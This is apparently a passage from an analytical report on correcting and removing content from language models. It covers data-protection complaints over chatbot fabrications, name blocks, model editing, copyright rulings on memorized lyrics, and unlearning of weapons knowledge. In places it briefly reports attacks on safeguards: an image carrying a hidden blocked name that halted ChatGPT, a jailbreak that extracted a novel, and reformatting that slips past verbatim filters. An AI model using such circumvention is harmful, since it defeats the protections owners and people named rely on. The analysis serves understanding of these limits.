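Deletion doesn't work against a fabricated claim, because there is no record of it to delete. Retraining the model from scratch without any page about Edda could even make things worse, since more of its output about Edda would be guesswork.

Suppressing the false answer does not produce the true one either. Suppose a model asked for someone's date of birth gives a particular wrong date with probability $p$ and the right date with probability $c$. If a developer makes that wrong date impossible and the other answers keep their proportions, the probability of the right date becomes

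$$c' = \frac{c}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.30$ and $c = 0.01$, the probability of the correct date rises from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. The model would still give a wrong date more than 98 percent of the time, though which wrong date it gave would be harder to predict.

A fabricated claim can also become a stored error. If a company trains its next model on users' conversations containing the claim, or on news reports about it, the claim enters the training data.

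### The duty to be accurate

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate given the purposes for which it uses them. Article 16 adds a right to rectification, under which people can have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. Inaccuracy is enough for rectification, whereas erasure requires one of six grounds.

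EU law has required personal data to be accurate since 1995, when the data was typically an entry in a file. When a chatbot fabricates a claim about someone, the inaccurate data is most obviously the chatbot's answer. Even the Hamburg authority, which denies that language models store personal data, accepts that people have rights over a chatbot's output.

A developer can reply that its product generates text and is not a reference work, so its purpose does not require accuracy. This argument is weak for a chatbot that people use to look each other up, and weaker still if the chatbot can search the web. The developer can also argue that it has already taken every reasonable step. This argument is harder to dismiss, because what is reasonable depends on what the available methods can do.

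### The complaints against OpenAI

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb brought a test case in April 2024 after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identifies the complainant as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block data on certain prompts, such as Schrems's name, but only by blocking everything else about him too. OpenAI has since told the Canadian regulators that its blocklist can hide single details about a public figure. The objection that blocking removes too much is therefore much weaker now, though hiding a wrong date still doesn't supply the right one.

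In the second, more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out that ChatGPT gave the right home town, Trondheim, and the right number of sons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model had learned these details or guessed them. If it had learned them, deleting them would have removed the true part of the story, but the model could still have made up another story about him.

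In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian data-protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for temporary limits on the use of Holmen's data and suggested a fine. Fine-tuning the model is difficult, but deleting the output is simple because it is a saved conversation.

By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web when someone asked about a person, and it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this is not enough, because false data may remain inside the system and the GDPR covers internal data as well as what users see. The argument is strong for a stored error but weaker for Holmen, because nobody has established that the murder story was ever in the training data. The model may have guessed when it should not have, in which case there is no stored record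 to correct.

Neither complaint has produced a decision. The Austrian authority tried to reach a settlement in the birth-date case, then concluded that it could not decide the case alone. According to noyb's log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Irish Data Protection Commission's complaint-handling unit has had the case since January 2025. It was still pending late that year. The Irish commission has also taken the lead in Holmen's case, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026.

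Such cases can end without a finding on whether the company met its duties, as an earlier Dutch complaint against OpenAI did. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the complainant wanted a copy of all personal data that OpenAI had used for training, and was dissatisfied with the information it sent in October 2024. In November, OpenAI reported that it had found no trace of their email address in its training data, but acknowledged that such a search could not find every mention of them. It promised to filter their verified details out of future training. The commission asked the complainant to write back if they were not satisfied. When it heard nothing, it treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn.

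Italy went further and fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues note that a court later set the decision aside. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court ruled only that the Italian authority lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the other nine grounds of appeal. The judgment therefore doesn't settle what accuracy requires of a chatbot.

### Blocking a name

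In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer." Edwards (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, reported that several other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood went to prison in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose, and that a student had accused Turley of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and lifted that block.

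A hard-coded name block very reliably prevents false statements that use the name, because the software blocks the name every time it comes up. But it applies to everyone who shares the name. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not get help with a class list, and another Jonathan Turley could not get a cover letter with his name on it. None of these people had asked for protection, and they had no obvious way to find out why the chatbot failed. The block also stopped the chatbot from giving accurate descriptions of the protected person by name.

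Blocking names also gave strangers a new way to interfere with ChatGPT. Edwards described how a researcher hid the name "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image, which made ChatGPT stop when it processed the image. A website owner could put a blocked name on a page to keep the chatbot from summarizing it.

### What defamation suits have produced

Courts have moved faster than data-protection authorities. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that Walters lost on three separate grounds. The journalist had read OpenAI's warnings and did not believe the claim. Walters could not show that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone that it had known the claim was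 probably false. He also admitted that he had suffered no damage. These facts were so favorable to OpenAI that the ruling is a poor guide to a case in which an employer or neighbor believes the chatbot.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements by its AI. They settled that August, and he then advised the company on AI bias, a remedy few people could expect. In October 2025 he sued Google for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Google said publicly that most of the issues concerned Bard, an older chatbot, and that it had dealt with them in 2023.

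In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's lawsuit against Google. Its decision, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between August and October 2025. Four place him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Others accuse him, in differing versions, of rape, stalking, abusing an ex-wife who does not exist, and shooting a man in the leg. If the list is accurate, correcting any one statement would have done little to prevent the others.

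As a public figure, Starbuck must eventually prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He had written to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. The judge had not seen the letters, but held that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who then did nothing. This gives companies a reason to act on specific complaints.

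The ruling is otherwise a weak precedent, because at this stage a plaintiff only has to describe a case that could possibly succeed. Starbuck relied partly on AI output stating that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on its output for this point. That is a good objection, since a model that makes up crimes can also make up numbers, but the judge left it for later. She also declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there is evidence of which users saw them.

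German courts have granted a more direct remedy, an order to stop. In LG Hamburg (2025), xAI's chatbot Grok had posted that the campaign group Campact gets a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI offered no evidence. The Hamburg regional court banned the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that xAI had adopted the chatbot's words as its own by publishing them on Grok's account, and reasoned that users would give them particular weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts.

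The Munich case about Google's AI Overviews ended in a similar ban. LG München I (2026) prohibits eight claims about one publishing company and seven about its subsidiary, in the form they appeared in. The publishers said the AI had mixed them up with unrelated firms. By the time of the judgment, Google's summary had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google argued that this removed any risk of repetition, but the court issued the ban anyway. Google plans to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

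These orders forbid specific statements and let the company decide how to prevent them. This suits the technology because a judge does not have to decide whether the company has changed the model's weights. But each order covers only the statements it lists, and the chatbot can still produce new false ones.

### Editing the model as a form of correction

A developer that wants the model itself to give the right answer could try model editing. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT need a subject, a relation and a new answer. Schrems's date of birth fits this pattern, but Holmen's case doesn't, because the right answer to "What was he convicted of?" is "nothing," and the developer would have to anticipate every other crime the model might invent. The developer could instead edit the model to answer that it has no information about Holmen, but that is closer to a refusal than a correction.

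Even simple edits succeed less often than early results suggested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing methods on ordinary questions that models had answered wrongly. The methods succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. One main reason was that the earlier tests gave the model the correct beginning of the answer before checking each following token. Suppose a model gets each of five tokens right 90 percent of the time under those conditions. Its score would be 90 percent, but when it has to write the whole answer unaided, it would get all five right only

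$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59 percent of the time. An early mistake also tends to throw off the rest of the answer, which the easier test conceals. A person who requests a correction cares about the answer that users actually get.

A correction should also change the facts that follow from it, which researchers call ripple effects. If Edda has moved from Leeds to York, her local council and nearest railway station have changed too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test from 5,000 edits and found that the leading methods failed to change related facts consistently. A ROME edit does not reliably carry over even to the same fact asked in reverse. An edited model might give the right answer when asked directly whether someone like Holmen was convicted, but still produce advice to a school against hiring him.

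Edits can also affect other people with the same name. ROME identifies a person by a key computed from their name, so an edit meant for one Edda Varley will probably change the answers about another. ROME is also designed to make an edit work in any context, but a person with a namesake needs an edit that applies only when the context points to the right person. Name blocks affect namesakes too, but the problem is harder to notice with an edit because the chatbot gives a confident answer instead of an error message.

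Standard tests can also miss spill-over between different names. In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) placed the edited statement just before a question about something else. The edited models gave wrong answers much more readily than in the usual tests. This matters because users often ask about one person right after reading about another in the same conversation.

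The last difficulty is that corrections arrive one after another. When Yang and colleagues applied edits in sequence, existing methods failed drastically after 1,000. Google received about 177,000 delisting requests from Europe in 2024. If a chatbot company received 1 percent as many correction requests, it would reach 1,000 in about seven months. Papers on newer methods, such as BetaEdit, report much better results. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports up to a million edits with high accuracy. If these results hold up in tests where the model has to write its own answers, the damage from repeated edits may be the easiest of these problems to solve.

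Edits also do not carry over to the next model. A developer would have to keep a list of corrections, then recompute and retest each edit for the new weights. An edit to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 would have been lost when OpenAI retired that model.

### Corrected sources, filters and warnings

Operators can instead give the model the right information when someone asks a question. Software finds a reliable page and adds its text to the prompt, and the model answers from that text. Cohen and colleagues found that putting the new fact in the prompt beat all the editing methods on their test of ripple effects. The model can then reason from the corrected fact as it would from anything else in the prompt. An operator can update the source in minutes, and the correction still works if the model is replaced.

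Holmen's experience supports this approach, since the false story stopped when ChatGPT began to search the web. But it is a single case, and the new version of ChatGPT also had a new model. Retrieval can also introduce errors, as in Munich, where a summary based on web pages attributed other firms' misconduct to the wrong publisher. It also depends on a reliable page about the person. Most private people have none, and they should not have to publish details of their lives to stop a chatbot from making them up. For them, the best answer is usually that the chatbot has no information. noyb made the same point about Schrems's date of birth, which ChatGPT kept guessing. Training a model to give that answer about people it has learned little about would also help those who never find out what its answers about them contain.

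Retrieval has no effect when someone runs a downloaded model without a search tool. An edit is stored in the weights, but it affects only people who download the edited version.

Filters are better suited to stopping a particular accusation than to correcting it. A filter that blocks "Holmen" together with "murder" would prevent the false story, but it would also block an accurate report that ChatGPT had falsely accused him. Grasshoff and colleagues see little role for such filters in rectification, except as an emergency step when all other measures would be disproportionate. Such a filter is still useful while a company works on a better fix, especially if the accusation could put someone in danger.

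Disclaimers are the easiest measure to adopt and do the least for the person concerned. A warning that appears under every answer cannot help a reader tell true statements from false ones. Disclaimers did help OpenAI against Walters, where the reader was a journalist who already distrusted ChatGPT. In Hamburg, by contrast, Grok's description of its own answers as factual counted against xAI. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force said in a preliminary report in May 2024 that telling users answers may be wrong is useful but does not satisfy the GDPR's duty to be accurate.

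## Copyright orders that require works to be taken out of models

The German judges who ruled on false statements banned particular outputs but did not order changes to the models' weights. In November 2025, the Munich regional court went further in a copyright case. It forbade OpenAI to copy the lyrics of nine German songs into its language models or show them to users.

### Two bans for nine songs

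GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, brought the case. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT in plain German for the lyrics of nine songs, without letting it search the web, and it returned recognizable versions of all nine. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics.

LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) contains two separate bans, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The first covers whole or partial copies of the lyrics inside language models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The second covers a chatbot's outputs, including altered versions of the lyrics. A filter that caught every recognizable version would satisfy the ban on outputs but leave the copies in the weights.

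Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to human senses, even if that takes a device. The judges compared the models to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. They thought it was enough that simple prompts produced the lyrics, and that GEMA did not have to show which weights held them or how memorization works.

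OpenAI argued that a user can provoke a model into producing almost anything. To illustrate this, it wrote a prompt with 13 riddles whose one-word answers, joined together, formed lines from two of the songs. The judges replied that GEMA's plain questions were very different from this prompt.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticizes the court for accepting curated screenshots as proof that the models stored the songs. The court has the better argument that the models had memorized at least some of the lyrics, since a model wouldn't reproduce several verses of a song word for word by luck, and GEMA filed further outputs for every song. The judges' finding that the lyrics had passed into the weights in full is less certain. For Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", they relied on four matching lines totaling 15 words, and for "36 Grad", the chatbot got the chorus right but invented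 the first verse. An expert with access to the models could have measured the probability of each line.

### OpenAI's claim that unlearning is impossible

OpenAI told the court that nobody can reverse a completed training run and that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn particular content. It warned that a ban might force it to withdraw from Germany, asked for a grace period of at least six months, and offered to pay compensation instead.

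Some data-protection authorities accept a filter when retraining would be disproportionate, so an argument like this can help a company with them. It did not persuade the Munich judges, who refused the grace period because OpenAI had known about the problem since GEMA's warning letter of November 6, 2024. OpenAI says it needs six months to train a new model, so it could already have done so. The judges added that injunctions usually cause hardship, that other companies offer similar technology, and that OpenAI could buy a license.

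The judges also refused OpenAI's offer to pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction. German law allows such a payment only if the infringer acted neither intentionally nor negligently. The judges held that OpenAI had known about memorization since 2021, when researchers, including an OpenAI employee, published a study in which they extracted training text from GPT-2.

The technical difficulty even counted against the company. An exception in EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns and other information. The court held that this exception covers copies made to prepare training data but not copies that remain in the finished model. It reasoned that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

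Approximate unlearning is unlikely to satisfy the judgment. LG München I stated that a copy exists even if extracting the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights. By that reasoning, if a model has unlearned a novel but reproduces much of it once someone rounds the weights, it probably still contained a copy after the unlearning.

The judges' solution is harder to carry out than they suggest. A new model will lack the lyrics only if OpenAI finds and removes every version of them in its training data, and experiments on web text have shown that searches easily miss near-duplicates. Some of GEMA's prompts asked for guitar chords. Web pages for guitarists print chords between the words of a song, so a search for the exact lyrics would miss those pages. OpenAI could probably deal with nine famous songs by hand, but GEMA represents far more songs than that.

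GEMA did not ask the court to order the models destroyed. German copyright law expressly allows a company to object that destruction would be disproportionate, but the judges noted that it has no such rule for injunctions. They did not decide whether a general principle of proportionality applies, and they found no special hardship even if it does. A company may therefore find it harder to resist a ban on keeping copies in a model than a demand to destroy the model, although it may have to retire the model in both cases.

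OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce each ban by putting up €200,000 as security. JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI as saying that the ruling concerned only "a limited set of lyrics." The order covers only those lyrics, but the court's reasoning applies to any text that a model has memorized.

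In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court again treated memorization in the model as copying. The court also found that Suno had obtained the songs by circumventing YouTube's download restrictions. Suno must pay damages, according to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026), and may not generate close imitations of six songs, according to *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* (The Munich Eye).

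### Courts disagree about whether a model is a copy

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, had sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its complaint about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It dropped its complaint about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question, so a filter was enough to end that part of the dispute.

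The remaining issue was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. The judge held that it was not, because the finished model did not store Getty's photographs, even though training on them had changed its weights. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

The Suno ruling, which The Freelance describes as a direct contradiction of *Getty*, does rest on different reasoning, but the courts also had different facts. The London judge decided *Getty* on the basis that the model stored none of the photographs, while in Munich GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics. A British court with similar evidence of memorization might still find that a model contains a copy. *Getty* does rule out the broader argument that a model infringes simply because a company trained it on protected works.

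The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) could settle the matter for the EU, but it may avoid doing so. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the CJEU. The Munich judges saw no need to refer questions of their own and expected the CJEU to address model training in the Hungarian case.

On November 3, 2026, the court's adviser recommended that it not address that subject. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar calls the two questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discusses them anyway but warns that some of his views are provisional. He considers that training involves acts of reproduction, and concludes that applying the data-mining exception to it would not unreasonably harm copyright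 holders.

That would favor developers, but it would not necessarily help a company whose model contains a copy of a work. The Munich court accepted that the exception covers preparing training data but held that it does not cover what remains in the weights. The CJEU need not follow the opinion, but if it does, the Munich appeal may be the next chance for a court to consider whether a trained model contains copies.

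Szpunar wants the court to answer questions about articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering a user. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarizes his view that this can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) gives examples, including answers that let readers skip the article and scraping that gets past a paywall. Google could comply with a ruling that followed his view by changing what Gemini retrieves and how it answers, without changing the model.

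American law is unsettled too, with more than a hundred lawsuits pending. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, find little guidance in the statute or earlier cases. They predict that courts will most likely take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract that work without much difficulty, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, but had no clients when the article appeared.

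The US Copyright Office took a similar position in its May 2025 report on AI training. It wrote that a model's weights contain a copy of a work only if the model has retained or memorized substantial protected expression from it. In 2023 the Office had asked the public whether a model can "unlearn" a work and whether this is economically feasible. The 2025 report supports suppression in one respect, because effective limits on a model's output can count in the developer's favor when judges decide whether training was fair use.

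If Lemley and Cooper are right, unlearning could help a developer more in an American court than in Munich. If a model reproduces a song only after further training or expert manipulation, an American court might no longer find that the model contains a copy, but the Munich court probably still would.

### How much of a book a model can hold

Whether a work is easy to extract is something researchers can measure. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did so for open-weight models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They divided books into overlapping passages, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. With $t_i$ for the tokens of the continuation and $x$ for the opening, this is

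$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{50} \Pr(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

The standard is demanding because $p$ is the product of fifty token probabilities. For $p$ to reach 50 percent, the model has to give the right tokens an average probability of about 98.6 percent. At 90 percent per token, $p$ falls to about 0.5 percent.

The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had at least a 50 percent chance of reproducing passages that make up 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel. For an earlier Llama model of similar size, the figure was 4.4 percent. The researchers later got Llama 3.1 to generate nearly the whole novel almost word for word, starting from the book's opening words. But most books were hardly memorized. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the figure was 0.13 percent.

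Kadrey was the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta, and the judge noted in 2025 that nobody had got Llama to produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. This is consistent with Llama having memorized a global bestseller, because memorization varies by book, and Llama did not memorize a lesser-known fantasy novel. A court that wants to order removal would therefore need evidence about each work, since one striking example does not show that a model holds everything it trained on.

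These figures also show how much depends on what "easy to extract" means. If someone asks $n$ times for a passage with probability $p$, the chance of getting it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose unlearning lowers the average probability per token from 98.6 to 90 percent. The passage then appears about once in 200 attempts instead of once in two, so an ordinary reader would think it had been removed. But someone who ran the prompt 1,000 times would still have a more than 99 percent chance of getting the passage at least once. A judge would have to decide whether to test for removal with a single prompt, as a reader would, or with a thousand, as an expert could. GEMA's lawyers got their evidence by asking simple questions, so it would meet either test.

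Hosted models also have filters and refusal training, but these do not always stop users from extracting a book. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues used a jailbreak to recover about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

### Destruction under American law

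Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies as part of a final judgment. The same power covers printing plates, master tapes and "other articles" that can be used to make such copies.

A copyright holder could apply section 503 of the US Copyright Act to a model in two ways. It could argue that the weights are themselves an infringing copy, which depends on the dispute over memorization. It could also argue that the model is equipment for making copies, like a printing plate. The second argument does not require the weights to be a copy, but the plaintiff must still prove that the model can produce infringing copies. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* asked the court under section 503 to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles.

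The power is discretionary, and a judge might hesitate to destroy a language model because, unlike a printing plate for a pirated novel, it has many uses unrelated to the plaintiff's work. The words "other reasonable disposition" are broad enough for the judge to order something milder instead, such as unlearning or retraining. The judge would then need a way to check that the developer had complied, which would be difficult.

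Even if a court finds that a model contains copies of works, the copying may be fair use under United States law. In June 2025, in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training models on their books was fair use, even though he assumed, as the authors contended, that the trained models kept compressed copies. The authors had not complained about outputs, and Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to keep infringing text from reaching them. But he did not excuse the company for downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library.

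Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, unless it had a legal duty to keep them. The settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy, retrain or alter any Claude model. It released only claims about past conduct, and did not release claims about infringing outputs.

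The destruction clause was easy to carry out because it covered ordinary files, which a company can locate and delete. It also matched the part of the ruling that the authors had won. Alsup's ruling on fair use had left them little basis for demanding changes to model weights, so the clause is poor evidence that courts or authors consider such changes unnecessary.

An order to delete even ordinary files can conflict with a duty to preserve evidence. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in November 2024 and asked the court, among other things, to have its material deleted. In January 2025, OpenAI argued that deleting training data would breach its obligations in the United States, which required it to preserve the data for pending lawsuits. The objection is reasonable while those lawsuits continue, but it concerns the stored training data. It would not prevent a company from keeping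 a sealed copy for the courts and taking a model out of service.

### What remains when the text is gone

Copyright protects an author's expression and generally leaves facts, ideas and style free to use. This makes unlearning a narrower task than it is for privacy or weapons. A court may want a model that can no longer recite a novel but can still discuss its plot, because teachers and critics discuss plots too.

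A detailed retelling or an unauthorized sequel with the same characters can infringe copyright even if it does not repeat the original's exact wording. The Munich court's ban on outputs extends to altered lyrics, and the judges found infringement even where the chatbot had mixed genuine lines with invented ones. A developer that removes only the exact text may therefore not have removed enough.

The best-known attempt to remove a work more thoroughly is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft. They wanted Llama 2 to continue sentences about Harry Potter as a model unfamiliar with the books would. They replaced distinctive names and phrases with ordinary ones, used the model to predict what would come next in the altered text, and trained it on those predictions. About an hour of computing on one graphics processor sharply reduced the model's apparent familiarity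 with the books.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch et al., 2024) then tested the result. The unlearning appeared successful on the original measure of familiarity, but the model answered ordinary questions about Harry Potter about as well as it had before. The unlearning had also damaged its knowledge of related subjects. Copyright holders mostly cannot stop others from using the knowledge that remained, such as who the characters are, but a model could use it to write an unauthorized sequel.

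*CopyBench* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, tested separately whether models reproduce the wording of novels and whether stories they write borrow a novel's events and characters. Methods that intervene while a model is answering mainly reduced copied wording and left the borrowed events and characters in place. Some training meant to improve a model's behavior also reduced copied wording but could increase the borrowing of events and characters. The test shows what these methods miss, but not how often a court would find infringement, because many of the borrowed plot elements it counts would be lawful.

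Filters for exact text can also fail to block the text they target. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2022) describes a filter that reliably prevented a model from copying its training data word for word. Users could get around it by asking for small changes in style, such as writing everything in capital letters. The filter then found no exact match, though any reader would have recognized the text. Such a filter would not satisfy the Munich court, which asks whether the lyrics are recognizable.

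Unlearning a work's exact text may not last, because further training on related material can bring the wording back. A company that uses unlearning to remove a novel from a model and later fine-tunes the model on book reviews could undo the removal without noticing.

### Filter, unlearn, retrain or pay

A company that has lost a copyright case, or expects to, has four main options.

| Remedy | Copy in the weights | Outputs | Main difficulty |
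|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Stays | Blocks close matches | Misses altered versions; needs the works or fingerprints of them |
| Approximate unlearning | May stay in recoverable form | Makes the text less likely | Hard to prove; can damage other abilities |
| Retraining, and retiring the old model | Gone if the developer found every version | May still resemble the work | Takes months and costs a great deal |
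| Payment or license | Stays, with permission | Depends on the terms | Needs the owner's consent |

A filter suits a plaintiff who objects only to what users see, and it was enough for that part of Getty's case. It is also the only remedy a company can put in place within days. Its value depends on how the operator tests it, so a court should ask for tests with altered lyrics and unusual requests. A filter that catches only exact copies will miss much of what the Munich judges prohibited.

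Unlearning is hard to justify as the sole response to a ban on copies in the weights. It is easier to justify as an addition to a filter on a hosted model, because it reduces how often the filter has to block output. If American courts adopt the functional test that Lemley and Cooper predict, unlearning may even be enough to defeat the claim that the model contains a copy. The developer would still need evidence from someone who had tried hard to extract the work and failed.

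Retraining is the most direct way to comply with the Munich order, as long as the developer also takes the old model out of service. Retiring a model does not by itself end the dispute. The court imposed its bans even though ChatGPT had stopped using GPT-4 in Germany in April 2025, more than six months before the judgment. Under German law, a past infringement creates a presumption that the company will repeat it, which the company can rebut only with a binding promise to pay a penalty if it does. A newer model that had memorized the same lyrics would probably violate the order too.

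Even successful retraining removes only the influence of the works that the developer took out of the training data, so the model may still produce material that the copyright holder wanted removed. One image model drew Mickey Mouse even though it was trained without Disney's own pictures. This risk is smaller for song lyrics, since no model will reconstruct several verses of a song that it never processed.

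Music companies have used settlements to get models retired. Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025, and they announced that Suno would introduce models trained on licensed music in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. The settlement let both sides avoid arguing about what the old weights contained. It was also cheaper for Suno than an immediate ban, because the old models could stay in service until their replacements were ready. Retiring a model ends customers' access to it but does not necessarily involve deleting the weights, so a copyright holder who wants them deleted should put that in the agreement.

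A settlement also binds only the parties to it. Suno's agreement with Warner did not stop GEMA from winning its own case eight months later. A developer that trained on millions of works may have to settle with many owners, each of whom can ask for different terms.

Paying for a license avoids the technical problem of removing works from a model. According to JUVE Patent, OpenAI will probably have to accept a GEMA license if it loses its appeal. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that GEMA wants fees for training, for outputs that reproduce songs and for what users do with those outputs. A license makes sense when the owner's main complaint is lost income, since the writers get paid and the model can keep the lyrics. It does not help a novelist who does not want a machine to use the book, whatever the price. If a court lets the company pay instead of obeying an injunction, it in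 effect forces that novelist to sell permission to use the book.

A court has fewer remedies to choose from once a company has published a model's weights, because the company can no longer filter or correct the downloaded copies. If the weights of Llama 3.1 contain a copy of a Harry Potter novel, every download makes another copy of the novel. A court could order Meta to stop distributing the model, but payment is the only remedy Meta could provide by itself for the copies already downloaded.

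## Removing weapons-relevant knowledge

Weapons-relevant knowledge is harder to specify for removal than a song or novel that a copyright holder can name, because much of what a weapon-maker needs to know is ordinary science, spread over textbooks and thousands of research papers.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* told governments in May 2024 that machine unlearning can help remove undesirable capabilities. Later that year, researchers recovered much of the weapons-related knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove.

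Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, concluded that unlearning cannot be a complete way to control what models can do. They considered privacy its most viable use because a privacy request concerns specific, identifiable data. That view is optimistic about privacy, because it is hard to find everything a model has learned about one person, but an ability to help with weapons is even harder to identify.

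The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists filtering training data as an example of a safeguard, along with refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. Under the code, safeguards should be sufficiently robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Few of the unlearning methods tested so far would meet that standard in a model whose weights anyone can change.

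Developers have mostly relied on controlling access. *Deep Ignorance* quotes two decisions from 2025. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both companies guarded a dangerous ability that their models might have, which they can do only while they host the models.

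### Choosing the target

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge from capabilities. A fact may come from a few documents, whereas a capability combines many facts and skills that are each harmless alone. They warn that a model that has unlearned one way of making a dangerous chemical may work it out again from the general chemistry it still has, or arrive at a different method that is harder to detect. They report no experiment in which either happened, so these are possibilities to test for.

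Removing a wider range of knowledge would block more of these routes but would also remove useful science. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to develop biological weapons. Losing hazardous knowledge can also make a model less safe. For example, a model that no longer has knowledge of software security flaws may fail to detect them in the code it writes.

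Two percentages describe how a filter handles this choice. Recall is the share of relevant documents that it catches, and precision is the share of the documents it catches that are relevant:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents caught}}{\text{all relevant documents}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents caught}}{\text{all documents caught}}$$

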